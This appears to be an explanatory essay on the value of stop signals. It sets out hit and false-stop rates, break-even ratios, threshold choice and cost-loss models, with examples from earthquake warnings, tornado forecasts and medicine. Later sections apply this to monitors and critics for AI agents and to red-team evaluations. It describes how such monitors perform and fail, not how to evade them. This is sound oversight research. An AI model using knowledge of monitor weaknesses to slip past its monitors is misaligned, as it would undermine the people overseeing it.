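# How Reliable Must a Stop Signal Be to Be Worth Having?

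## The four outcomes of a stop signal and how they are counted

A stop signal is any alarm, veto or automatic classifier that halts an action or should prompt someone to halt it. Examples include hospital monitors, emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, people who approve a computer's commands before it runs them, and filters that block an AI system's output. Each misses some dangers and stops some harmless actions, so whoever installs one has to judge whether the dangers it catches are worth the interruptions.

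ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake early warning system for the West Coast, illustrates the four outcomes. Its sensors detect the fast, mostly harmless first wave of an earthquake, and the system sends a warning before the damaging wave arrives, so that people can take cover and trains can slow down. A warning of a real earthquake is a hit. A strong earthquake without a warning is a miss. A warning without an earthquake is a false stop. On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert sent one for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers: three gave false readings because of a communications fault, one was broken, and one in a built-up area had picked up local noise. A correct silence covers all the time when the ground is still and the system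 sends nothing.

In *CEEWS*, a presentation on the system's performance, Marty counted 106 true alerts, 3 false ones and 8 misses in California between October 2019 and August 2024. So 97% of the alerts were true, and the system caught 93% of the earthquakes it should have caught. These counts depend on how a false alert is defined. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked at 95 occasions when the system had estimated a magnitude of 4.5 or more. Seven were false under the system's internal rule, which counts an alert as true only if there was a catalogued earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds. Six of the seven were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. The share of true alerts is therefore 93% under the internal rule and 99% if any real earthquake counts.

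Neither source gives a count of correct silences, and it is hard to see how one could be made, because a quiet week might be one silence or a million, depending on how the time is divided. Without that count, we can't calculate how often the system fires when there is no danger, which is one of the two error rates that matter most. Systems that check items one by one, such as commands or suitcases, do not have this problem.

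### Rates and symbols

Suppose a filter checks 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. It fires on 80% of the dangerous actions and on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Filter fires | Filter stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 false stops | 98,901 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

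Five quantities describe this table. Several fields discovered them separately, which is why they have so many names.

| Quantity | Definition | Here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | Share of all cases that are dangerous | 0.001 | Prevalence, prior probability |
| Hit rate, H | Share of dangerous cases in which the signal fires | 0.8 | Recall, power, sensitivity (in medicine) |
| False-stop rate, F | Share of harmless cases in which the signal fires | 0.01 | False-alarm rate, type I error rate, 1 minus specificity |
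| Precision | Share of firings that concern a real danger | 0.074 | Positive predictive value |
| Likelihood ratio, H/F | How many times likelier the signal is to fire on a dangerous case than on a harmless one | 80 | Diagnosticity ratio |

For advisory alarms, which people are free to ignore, F is usually called the false-alarm rate, but that name is also used for a different quantity. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US weather warnings, uses it for the share of warnings that no event followed, which was 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003. That share is 1 minus precision and does not directly measure F. For the filter above, F is 1% while 93% of its firings are false, so a reader who confuses the two can be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred.

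B is the benefit of a correct stop, which is the loss avoided by stopping a dangerous action minus whatever is lost by stopping it. K is the loss from a false stop, when a harmless action does not go ahead. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a false alarm means a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, and a miss can mean a bomb on the plane. In this example, B is far larger than K. Whether a signal is worth having depends on p, H, F, B and K together, and the next section derives the rule.

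### Rare dangers

The filter's precision is the surprising number. It catches four dangers in five and disturbs only one harmless action in a hundred, and yet about 93 of every 100 stops are mistaken. The reason is that there are 999 harmless actions for each dangerous one, and 1% of a very large group is more than 80% of a very small one. In symbols:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The same relation is easier to use as odds. Before the filter fires, the odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 999. A firing multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 80, giving 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12. If the filter doesn't fire, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000, since 20 of the 98,921 actions it lets through are dangerous.

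Raising the hit rate hardly improves precision here. If the filter caught every danger, precision would rise from 7% to 9%. Cutting F from 1% to 0.1%, with H still at 80%, would raise it to 44%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reaches the same conclusion about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins: under reasonable assumptions about how rare break-ins are, the false-alarm rate limits what the software can do, and the rate it would need may be too low to achieve.

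Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of actions that are dangerous, so a precision figure is of little use without it. The same filter would have a precision of 90% in a setting where 1 action in 10 is dangerous. Its precision would be 99% on a test collection in which half the actions are dangerous, which a developer might use for convenience.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a signal gets right, can also mislead. Out of 100,000 actions, the filter correctly stops 80 harmful ones and correctly allows 98,901 harmless ones, so its accuracy is just under 99%. A filter that never fires would score higher, at 99.9%, because it would get all 99,900 harmless actions right, even though it would stop none of the 100 harmful ones.

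In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States, and he put their accuracy at 95.6% to 98.6%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 tornadoes forecast correctly, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

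The critic was right about the measure, but the forecasts were far from worthless. Finley's hit rate was 55% and his false-alarm rate 2.6%, so he was 21 times as likely to forecast a tornado when one was coming as when none was. Always forecasting no tornado would have caught none of the 51 tornadoes. Whether 28 hits justified 72 false alarms depends on B and K, and the Army eventually decided they did not. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would come to do more harm than the tornadoes.

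### Scores, thresholds and better detectors

H and F are linked because most stop signals reduce the evidence to a single score and fire when that score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory describes this link. It grew out of work on radar and communications equipment. In the early 1950s, statisticians and psychophysicists, who study how people perceive faint stimuli, turned it into a general method for separating how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes".

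In the standard version of the theory, the plotted scores of harmless cases form a bell curve. The scores of dangerous cases form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless cases look alarming and some dangerous ones look innocent. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). (In medicine, "sensitivity" means H instead.) The threshold is a vertical line on the plot. H is the fraction of the area under the dangerous curve that lies to the right of the line, and F is the same fraction for the harmless curve.

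The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example with d′ = 2. When the threshold is midway between the peaks of the two distributions, the hit rate H is 0.84 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.16. Moving the threshold one standard deviation to the left raises H to 0.98 and F to 0.50. The average of the correct rates for the two kinds of case, H and 1 − F, falls from 84% to 74%, although the ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

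One can also calculate d′ from the two rates, using d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the filter with H = 0.8 and F = 0.01, this gives 0.84 + 2.33, or about 3.17. Given d′, the theory predicts how the filter would perform at other thresholds. The next table shows these predictions for the same 100,000 actions and adds a better detector for comparison.

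| Detector and threshold | Hits | Misses | False stops | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3.17, low threshold | 94 | 6 | 4,995 | 2% |
| d′ = 3.17, original threshold | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7% |
| d′ = 3.17, high threshold | 53 | 47 | 100 | 35% |
| d′ = 4, threshold between the original and the high one | 92 | 8 | 466 | 16% |

Moving the original filter's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Lowering it cuts misses from 20 to 6 but adds about 4,000 false stops, while raising it removes nine-tenths of the false stops but more than doubles the misses. Only the better detector has fewer of both. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence from a firing is at one threshold. It doesn't show which detector is better, since for the original filter alone it ranges from about 19 at the low threshold to about 530 at the high one.

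The word "reliability" has the same problem. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) gave people one of several automated aids for a visual search task. All the aids had d′ = 2, so they were equally good at telling targets from non-targets. The aid that had to give a verdict every time was 84% reliable, measured as percent correct. Aids that could call a case uncertain were 90%, 94% or 96% reliable, depending on how many cases they left undecided. We therefore learn very little from a claim that a stop signal is "96% reliable", and a useful description of its reliability has to give H and F separately.

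Plotting H against F for every possible threshold produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. A detector no better than chance gives a straight diagonal, and better detectors give curves that bulge towards the corner where H is 1 and F is 0. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes the detector in one number. Landy shows that it equals the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random dangerous case than to a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike d′, it does not assume that scores follow bell curves, and real scores often don't. The filter's AUROC would be about 0.99 even though its precision is 7%, because AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold or on the base rate.

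Monitors for AI systems have the same structure. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm when a safety score drops below a threshold. Here low scores, rather than high ones, mean danger. In one experiment, the monitor looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems, using scores from either a separate model trained to grade each step of the reasoning or the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms limited to around 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using the separate model's scores and roughly half using the confidence scores. Adjusting the threshold on the confidence scores could raise the hit rate only by causing more false alarms.

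### Who acts on the signal

H and F describe when a signal fires. What happens after that depends on the system's design, which can take three basic forms. ShakeAlert's warnings are used in all three.

On a phone, the warning is an advisory alarm: people can drop, cover and hold on, or ignore it. The harm from a false alarm and the benefit of a true one therefore arise only to the extent that people respond.

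BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, also uses the warnings as a binding stop, meaning one that nobody can ignore. If the expected shaking is above a set level, a server signals the trains to slow down automatically from speeds of up to 70 miles per hour to about 27. Because no driver has to believe the warning, every hit brings its full benefit and every false stop causes its full delay.

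After a strong earthquake, some trains stay where they are until someone authorizes them to proceed. In this arrangement, called approval or veto, the action waits for a person's decision. That person acts as a detector, with a hit rate H (the share of dangerous actions refused) and a false-stop rate F (the share of harmless ones refused). Someone who approves everything has H = 0 and F = 0, like the filter that never fires, and will be right 99.9% of the time if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Approval also delays every action, including the harmless ones that the person lets through, and K does not include this delay.

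## Calculating the break-even point

A binding stop is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of its false stops. With probability p an action is dangerous, and the signal then fires with probability H and saves B. With probability 1 − p it is harmless, and the signal then fires with probability F and wastes K. Compared with having no stop, the average gain per action is

gain = pHB − (1 − p)FK − running costs

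Running costs are whatever the signal costs per action even when it stays silent, such as computing time or the delay while a person approves each command. Leaving them out for now, the gain is positive when pHB exceeds (1 − p)FK. Dividing both sides by pFB gives

H/F > ((1 − p)/p) × (K/B)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which the signal's likelihood ratio must exceed. It is the number of harmless actions for each dangerous one, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false stop to the benefit of a correct one.

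Having no stop is only one alternative. Another is to stop every action, which gains pB − (1 − p)K. The signal beats this if the harmless actions it lets through are worth more than the dangers it misses, so (1 − p)(1 − F)K must exceed p(1 − H)B. Rearranged, that is

((1 − p)/p) × (K/B) > (1 − H)/(1 − F)

A signal is therefore useful only when the break-even ratio lies between (1 − H)/(1 − F) and H/F. The break-even ratio depends on p, B and K, so no single level of accuracy is good enough in every case.

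### Two monitors compared

We can compare the filter from the previous section (H = 0.8, F = 0.01) with a much weaker one (H = 0.5, F = 0.2). Each checks 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The table shows the total gain over having no stop, in units of K.

| | B = 10K | B = 100K | B = 1,000K | B = 10,000K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good monitor | −199 | 7,001 | 79,001 | 799,001 |
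| Weak monitor | −19,480 | −14,980 | 30,020 | 480,020 |
| Stop everything | −98,900 | −89,900 | 100 | 900,100 |

The good monitor's window runs from a B/K of about 12.5 to about 4,900, and the weak monitor's runs from about 400 to about 1,600. Both limits come from the four outcome counts. B/K must be more than the number of false stops per hit (999/80 for the good monitor) and less than the number of correct silences per miss (98,901/20).

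Applying the same shortcut to the counts for Finley's tornado forecasts shows that the forecasts were worth acting on for anyone whose B was between 2.6 and 117 times K. General Hazen was right to end them only if a false alarm did at least 39% as much harm as a correct alarm did good. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula for the gain in 1884, for this kind of forecast. Böttcher and Felder (2025) point out in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that he did not consider the case where tornadoes are so likely that people should take precautions even without a forecast.

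The window has two ends because a firing and a silence call for different decisions only when B is neither too small nor too large relative to K. If the chance of danger after a firing or a silence is q, stopping gains qB and loses (1 − q)K on average, so stopping is better than continuing when q is greater than K/(K + B). A firing of the good monitor raises the chance of danger to 7.4%, and a silence lowers it to 0.02%. With B = 10K, stopping is better only above 9.1%, so it is best to let even flagged actions run and to remove the monitor. With B = 10,000K, stopping is better above 0.01%, so even an action that the monitor has passed is too risky. The best choice is then to stop every action, which in practice means forbidding that kind of action or sending every instance to a more reliable check.

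Running costs narrow the window from both sides. Suppose the good monitor costs 0.01K for every action it checks. The lower limit doubles, from 12.5K to 25K, because the monitor's false stops also cost about 0.01K per action there, so the running cost doubles the total. The upper limit falls only from about 4,945K to 4,895K. For the weak monitor, a running cost of more than about 0.3K per action closes the window. That could easily happen with human approval, if waiting for an answer costs nearly as much as a refusal.

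Medical researchers usually hold B and K fixed and express the window as a range of p. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports this range for a rapid genetic test in HIV patients who may have tuberculosis of the lungs. The action here is treatment, so "stop everything" becomes "treat without testing". The test is worth doing for a stable outpatient when the chance of tuberculosis is between 6.2% and 96%, and for an unstable one when it is between 0.92% and 77%. Both limits are lower for the sicker patient because an untreated infection would do more harm.

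### A monitor below its window

A monitor can detect most failures and still fall short of the break-even point. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on two AI models that controlled simulated robot arms using camera images and written instructions. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made too little progress for too long, which ended the attempt and started a new one. With the first model, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of those failures and stopped 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded, so its likelihood ratio was about 12.

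That was far too low. Stopping a failing attempt saves only the time left before it would have ended anyway, while a false stop requires a reset and a whole new attempt. By the paper's figures, the loss from a false stop (K) was about 14 times the saving from a correct one (B), which puts the break-even likelihood ratio at about 87. For the second model, the monitor had a ratio of about 7 and needed about 114 to break even. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express the same result as a maximum tolerable false-stop rate, which was 1.01% for the first model and 0.45% for the second.

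None of the monitors tested was shown to beat doing nothing in these two settings. The price of a reset was assumed, but for the first model the progress monitor still did worse than doing nothing after a tenfold change in the value of an attempt's time relative to a reset. Another monitor saved money in half of its tests on weakened robots, and saved the most where 34% of attempts failed. This fits the formula, in which more frequent failures lower the break-even ratio.

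### Choosing a threshold

The calculations so far treat H and F as fixed, but if the detector produces a score, its owner can change both by moving the threshold. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is the height of the curve for dangerous cases at that score divided by the height of the curve for harmless cases. Stopping is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds the break-even ratio, so the best threshold is the score at which the two are equal.

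For bell curves of equal width, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the position of this threshold. Measured in standard deviations to the right of the midpoint between the peaks, it is

ln(break-even ratio) / d′

When the break-even ratio is 1, the threshold is at the midpoint. Rarer dangers or more harmful false stops move it to the right, and a larger B moves it to the left. The next table applies the formula to the good monitor (d′ = 3.17) with the same 100,000 actions, and gains are again in units of K.

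| B | Hits | False stops | Gain at the best threshold | Gain at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 55 | 119 | 430 | −200 |
| 100K | 80 | 1,042 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000K | 94 | 5,653 | 88,700 | 79,000 |
| 10,000K | 99 | 19,556 | 970,000 | 799,000 |

The original threshold is almost exactly right for B = 100K. At B = 10K it does worse than having no stop, and at B = 10,000K it does worse than stopping everything, but changing the threshold makes the same detector worth having in both cases. The window therefore applies only to a detector at a given threshold, and an owner whose monitor falls outside it should try another threshold before removing the monitor.

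If scores follow perfect bell curves, some threshold always helps, because a high enough score is overwhelming evidence of danger. Real scores are often less informative. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of their eight combinations of monitor and response had thresholds so high that the monitor never fired in the final test.

On a ROC curve, the best threshold is the point where the slope equals the break-even ratio. The area under the curve (AUROC) doesn't locate that point. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents to predict unsafe behaviour. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, caught none of 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

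Gao states the aim in two ways. The first is to maximise benefit times hit rate, minus cost times false-alarm rate, minus the cost of monitoring. This is the gain formula above with the base rate included in the benefit and cost. The second is to catch as much as possible within a fixed false-alarm budget. A budget is easier to agree on, but setting one means guessing the ratio of B to K. For the good monitor at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a 5% budget is best only if B is about 820 times K.

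### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have a version of this calculation, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. A user can pay C for protection, such as gritting a road. If bad weather comes and the user has not paid, the loss is L. A false alarm therefore costs C, so K = C. A correct warning replaces a loss of L with a payment of C, so B = L − C. The user should pay when the chance of bad weather exceeds C/L, which is K/(K + B) again.

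Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, writes the expected loss per occasion as

pL − p(L − C)H + (1 − p)CF

The first term, pL, is the loss from never protecting, and the other two are the gain formula with its signs reversed. Comparing the total loss with pL and with C, the loss from always protecting, gives both ends of the window.

Richardson collects estimates of C/L that include 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for winter road gritting, so B is roughly 20 to 50 times K for the orchards and 7 times K for the roads. He also shows, using real forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain, that only users within a certain range of C/L benefited. These forecasts, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 did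 no better with the forecasts than they would have by always protecting or never protecting.

"Value" here means the share of a perfect forecast's benefit that the real forecast achieves, over and above the better of those two fixed policies. Its maximum is H − F. When the break-even ratio is 1, never stopping and always stopping cost the same, so knowing the base rate doesn't help at all and the signal has the most to add. In that case (1 − p)K equals pB, and the gain pHB − (1 − p)FK becomes pB(H − F). A perfect signal would gain pB. At any other break-even ratio one of the fixed policies is already better than the other, which leaves less for the signal to contribute. When dangers are rare enough that having no stop is the better policy, the value is

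H − F × break-even ratio

The maximum value, H − F, is 0.79 for the good monitor and 0.30 for the weak one. But H − F is a poor way to rank monitors for rare dangers. A third monitor, with H = 0.9 and F = 0.08, has a maximum of 0.82, slightly higher than the good monitor's. When p = 1/1,000 and B = 100K, however, the break-even ratio is about 10, and the third monitor's value drops to 0.10 while the good monitor's is 0.70.

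### Why free information can't hurt, and a binding stop can

In the first table, the weak monitor loses 14,980K when B = 100K because the stop is binding. If the same monitor only gave advice, a sensible operator would calculate that even a flagged action has just a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, ignore the alarm, and lose nothing.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected outcome of someone who uses it well. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof and finds the idea in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. A stop signal lets one choose the best action for when it fires and the best action for when it is silent, instead of a single action for all cases. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) note that information that doesn't improve a decision can be ignored. One can therefore still make the same choice in both cases, so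 the expected outcome can't be worse with the signal, and it is better whenever the signal would change the choice.

A binding stop removes the option of ignoring the signal. Its value can therefore be negative, so it needs to pass the break-even test before anyone installs it. Its advantages are speed and a response that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

Good's theorem doesn't show that advisory alarms are harmless in practice. According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that obtaining the information uses no resources and doesn't change the situation (his counterexample is a man in a film who lights a match to make sure it is dry). It also assumes that the user is certain to interpret the result correctly and then choose the best action. Real operators spend attention on every alarm, and false alarms make them slower to respond to true ones.

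### Very large or unknown stakes

The weak monitor is worth using only if B lies between 400K and 1,600K. Someone might defend it by saying that the harm is so great that any chance of catching it is worth having. That is a good reason to prefer the monitor to no stop, since a large enough B justifies any monitor as long as H is greater than F. But once B exceeds 1,600K, the same reasoning favors stopping every action, because the monitor lets through half the dangers, each of which is supposedly intolerable. A person who calls the stakes incalculable is unlikely to be able to place B within the range where the monitor is the best choice.

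This reply assumes that stopping everything does only as much harm as the individual false stops added together, but it may do far more. A hospital that cancelled one operation would lose an afternoon's work, but it would have to close if it cancelled them all. Where stopping everything isn't a real option, the upper limit rises or disappears, and a very large B does favour a weak monitor over none.

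Even then, the false stops waste working time. The weak monitor makes 400 of them for every danger it catches. If each wastes ten minutes, that is 67 hours of lost work per danger caught, compared with about two hours for the good monitor. Buying a better detector may be cheaper than losing that much work. The lost time is also more certain than the benefit, since false stops occur even if no disaster was ever coming.

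People who argue from large stakes also tend to leave out p. The worst outcomes are usually very unlikely, and whether a monitor is worth having depends on the product pB. If 1 action in a million is dangerous rather than 1 in 1,000, the lower limit on B rises to about 12,500K for the good monitor and 400,000K for the weak one.

Small values of p are also hard to measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who initially thinks an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. To approve the model, this regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would fail 1 test in 100, and 92,097 if it would fail 1 in 10,000.

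When the evidence gives only a range for p, one can calculate the signal's value at every p in the range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) recommends this for medical decisions. Suppose p could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The good monitor's window is 125K to 49,500K when p is 1 in 10,000, and 1.2K to 490K when p is 1 in 100. If B is between 125K and 490K, the good monitor is the right choice for any p in the range. The weak monitor's windows are 4,000K to 16,000K and 40K to 158K. These don't overlap, so no value of B makes it a safe choice across the whole range.

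The large-stakes argument is stronger when applied to the threshold. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, an essay that uses a building's sprinklers as its example, examines what happens if the owner misjudges the odds of danger by a factor of 20. It finds that underestimating the odds can be much worse than overestimating them, especially for unlikely disasters that would cause enormous losses. This is because overestimating can at worst lead to stopping everything, which causes a fixed loss, while the loss from a missed disaster grows with B.

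But the asymmetry holds only when the stakes really are that high. With the essay's bell curves (d′ = 2) and pB at 100 times (1 − p)K, underestimating loses about 3K per action and overestimating about 0.05K. If pB is instead a hundredth of (1 − p)K, overestimating is worse by the same factor of about 66.

Fear of a single ruinous loss is another reason to lower the threshold. Stephenson simulates a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes on 1 day in 30, with C/L at 0.1. A false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss. Minimizing losses in the worst 1% of months requires a false-alarm rate of 23%, which raises the hit rate from about half to three-quarters.

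The break-even point is often hard to calculate because people disagree about B. In the tuberculosis studies, calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment imply that doctors should treat when the chance of infection is above 2–3%, which makes B roughly 30 to 50 times K. Most doctors said they would wait until the chance was 20–50%, which implies that B is one to four times K. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating.

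Decision curve analysis, a method from medicine, plots a signal's net benefit over many values of K/(K + B), alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) advises averaging only over the range that people could reasonably defend, such as 5% to 20%, which puts B between 4K and 19K. With 1 dangerous action in 1,000, the weak monitor does worse than no stop across this range, and the good monitor at its original threshold does better than no stop only when B is above 12.5K.

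## What a stop achieves once it is given

The break-even rule takes B and K as given, but both depend on what happens after the signal fires. The signal can end a task, restart it, undo the last step, warn whoever is doing the work, or pass the work to someone more capable.

| Response | What a correct stop gains | What a false stop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The harm and wasted effort still to come | The whole task |
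| Retry | The same, plus a new chance of success | The work so far, and sometimes the task |
| Rollback | The effects of the last step, if they are reversible | A good step, and perhaps a good plan |
| Warning | Whatever the recipient then puts right | Attention, and perhaps a good plan |
| Handover | The tasks that the new worker can rescue | The new worker's time |

Refusing one command while leaving a coding agent free to try another route works much like a rollback.

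Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested two responses to the same alarms. Their monitor is a small language model that reads the recent steps of an AI coding agent and predicts whether it will fail to fix a software bug. At one threshold, it stopped 68% of the runs that would have failed and 24% of those that would have succeeded, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. One response was to restart the agent from scratch, and the other was to restart it with the old run's code edits, which it could use or discard. In the next table, B is the share of correctly stopped runs that the restart turned into successes, and K is the share of wrongly stopped runs that it turned into failures.

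| After the alarm | B | K | Break-even ratio | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | | | 66.6% |
| Restart from nothing | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 66.8% |
| Restart with the old edits on offer | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 71.8% |

Restarting from nothing ruined more than a quarter of the good runs it interrupted, so the monitor's benefits barely offset its harm. Keeping the edits cut that loss by two-thirds with the same detector. However, keeping the edits used 44% more computation than an unmonitored agent, while the plain restart used 18% more, so the owner has to decide whether solving five more tasks in a hundred justifies the extra computation.

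### When halting is dangerous

B can even be negative. An industrial robot arm bolted to the floor can stop safely by braking its joints, but a humanoid robot has to keep moving to stay upright. *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project page from the German university RPTU, explains that a humanoid whose joints suddenly locked would become a standing pendulum and fall uncontrollably, which might be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. If the average B is below zero, a detector with a higher hit rate makes things worse by causing more falls.

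According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), humanoid robots typically respond to an emergency stop with a fixed manoeuvre, whether or not they can stop safely from their current position. The paper proposes replacing this with a trained stopping manoeuvre and an estimate of whether it will work. If it probably won't, the robot switches to damping, which slows the joints instead of locking them.

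### Recoveries and disruptions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a response by running an AI agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | Still fails | Recovery |
| **Succeeds without it** | Disruption | Still succeeds |

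Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, r the share of those that recover, and d the share of the successes that the monitor disrupts. (This d has nothing to do with d′.) Among all tasks, a share pr recovers and a share (1 − p)d is lost, so

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr + pd is greater than d, which gives

p > d/(r + d)

This is the earlier gain formula with a completed task as the unit, r in place of HB and d in place of FK. The recovery rate r combines how often the monitor fires on a failing task with how often firing helps, so r can be low even if the monitor catches every failure. In d, F is the share of otherwise successful tasks on which the monitor fires at least once. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to fire during a task that is going well, so F can be high even if the monitor is accurate on single steps.

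Both things happened in the main experiment. The monitor, or "critic", was a small language model that predicted after each step whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from unseen tasks. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from multiple documents, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time alone and about 38% when the critic could undo its actions. The same critic lowered the success rate of GLM-4.7 by 0 to 4 percentage points and that of Qwen-3-8B by 2 to 7. In one run of 100 questions with Qwen-3-8B, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 questions. The agent alone failed only 42, so the critic must have intervened on at least 36 of the 58 it answered correctly, which makes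 F at least 62% per task.

Nearly all the disruptions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. When asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B immediately and correctly identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic then intervened, and the agent started searching, which triggered more alarms until it ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer to 46% of the questions with the critic in place, compared with 3% without it.

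Even perfect prediction would have gained little over having no critic. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that undoing actions only on tasks the agent was going to fail would have raised success by 4 points for MiniMax-M2.1 and by 8 for Qwen-3-8B. With H = 1 and F = 0 the gain is pB, so a correct intervention added only 0.11 of a completed task on average for the first agent and 0.18 for the second. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 11 points for both, although that too assumes a perfect judge.

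### Testing the rule on a pilot

The rule suggests a cheap test: run a small pilot, estimate p, r and d, and install the monitor only if p is well above d/(r + d). Vasudev and colleagues did this with Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by giving text commands. The agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%, and the predicted gain was

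0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The pilot's measured gain from undoing actions was also 4.7 points, but this is no confirmation, because r and d came from the same runs.

The full set of 202 tasks is a better test. The agent failed 94% of them, and at that failure rate the pilot's r and d predict a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions gained only 1 or 2 points. The best of the four versions tested, which used warnings, gained 2.8 points, less than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect.

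One reason is that an agent that nearly always fails provides few successes to disrupt. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, nine of which were disrupted. With so few successes, a few different outcomes would have changed d a great deal.

Luck also distorts the threshold. An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next without any monitor, so even a monitor that never fired would appear to cause recoveries and disruptions, in equal numbers on average. When these counts are equal, d/(r + d) equals p, the observed failure rate. A threshold close to p may mean only that the monitor does very little. Running the unmonitored agent twice would show how much of r and d is due to chance.

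The change in success rate is a safer guide than r and d separately. Across HotPotQA and a second set of tasks combined, the paper reports 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B, yet every version of the critic lowered that agent's success rate on both sets.

### Errors that need no response

Stopping an agent after a real error can be unnecessary, because the agent may correct the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents using websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46%.

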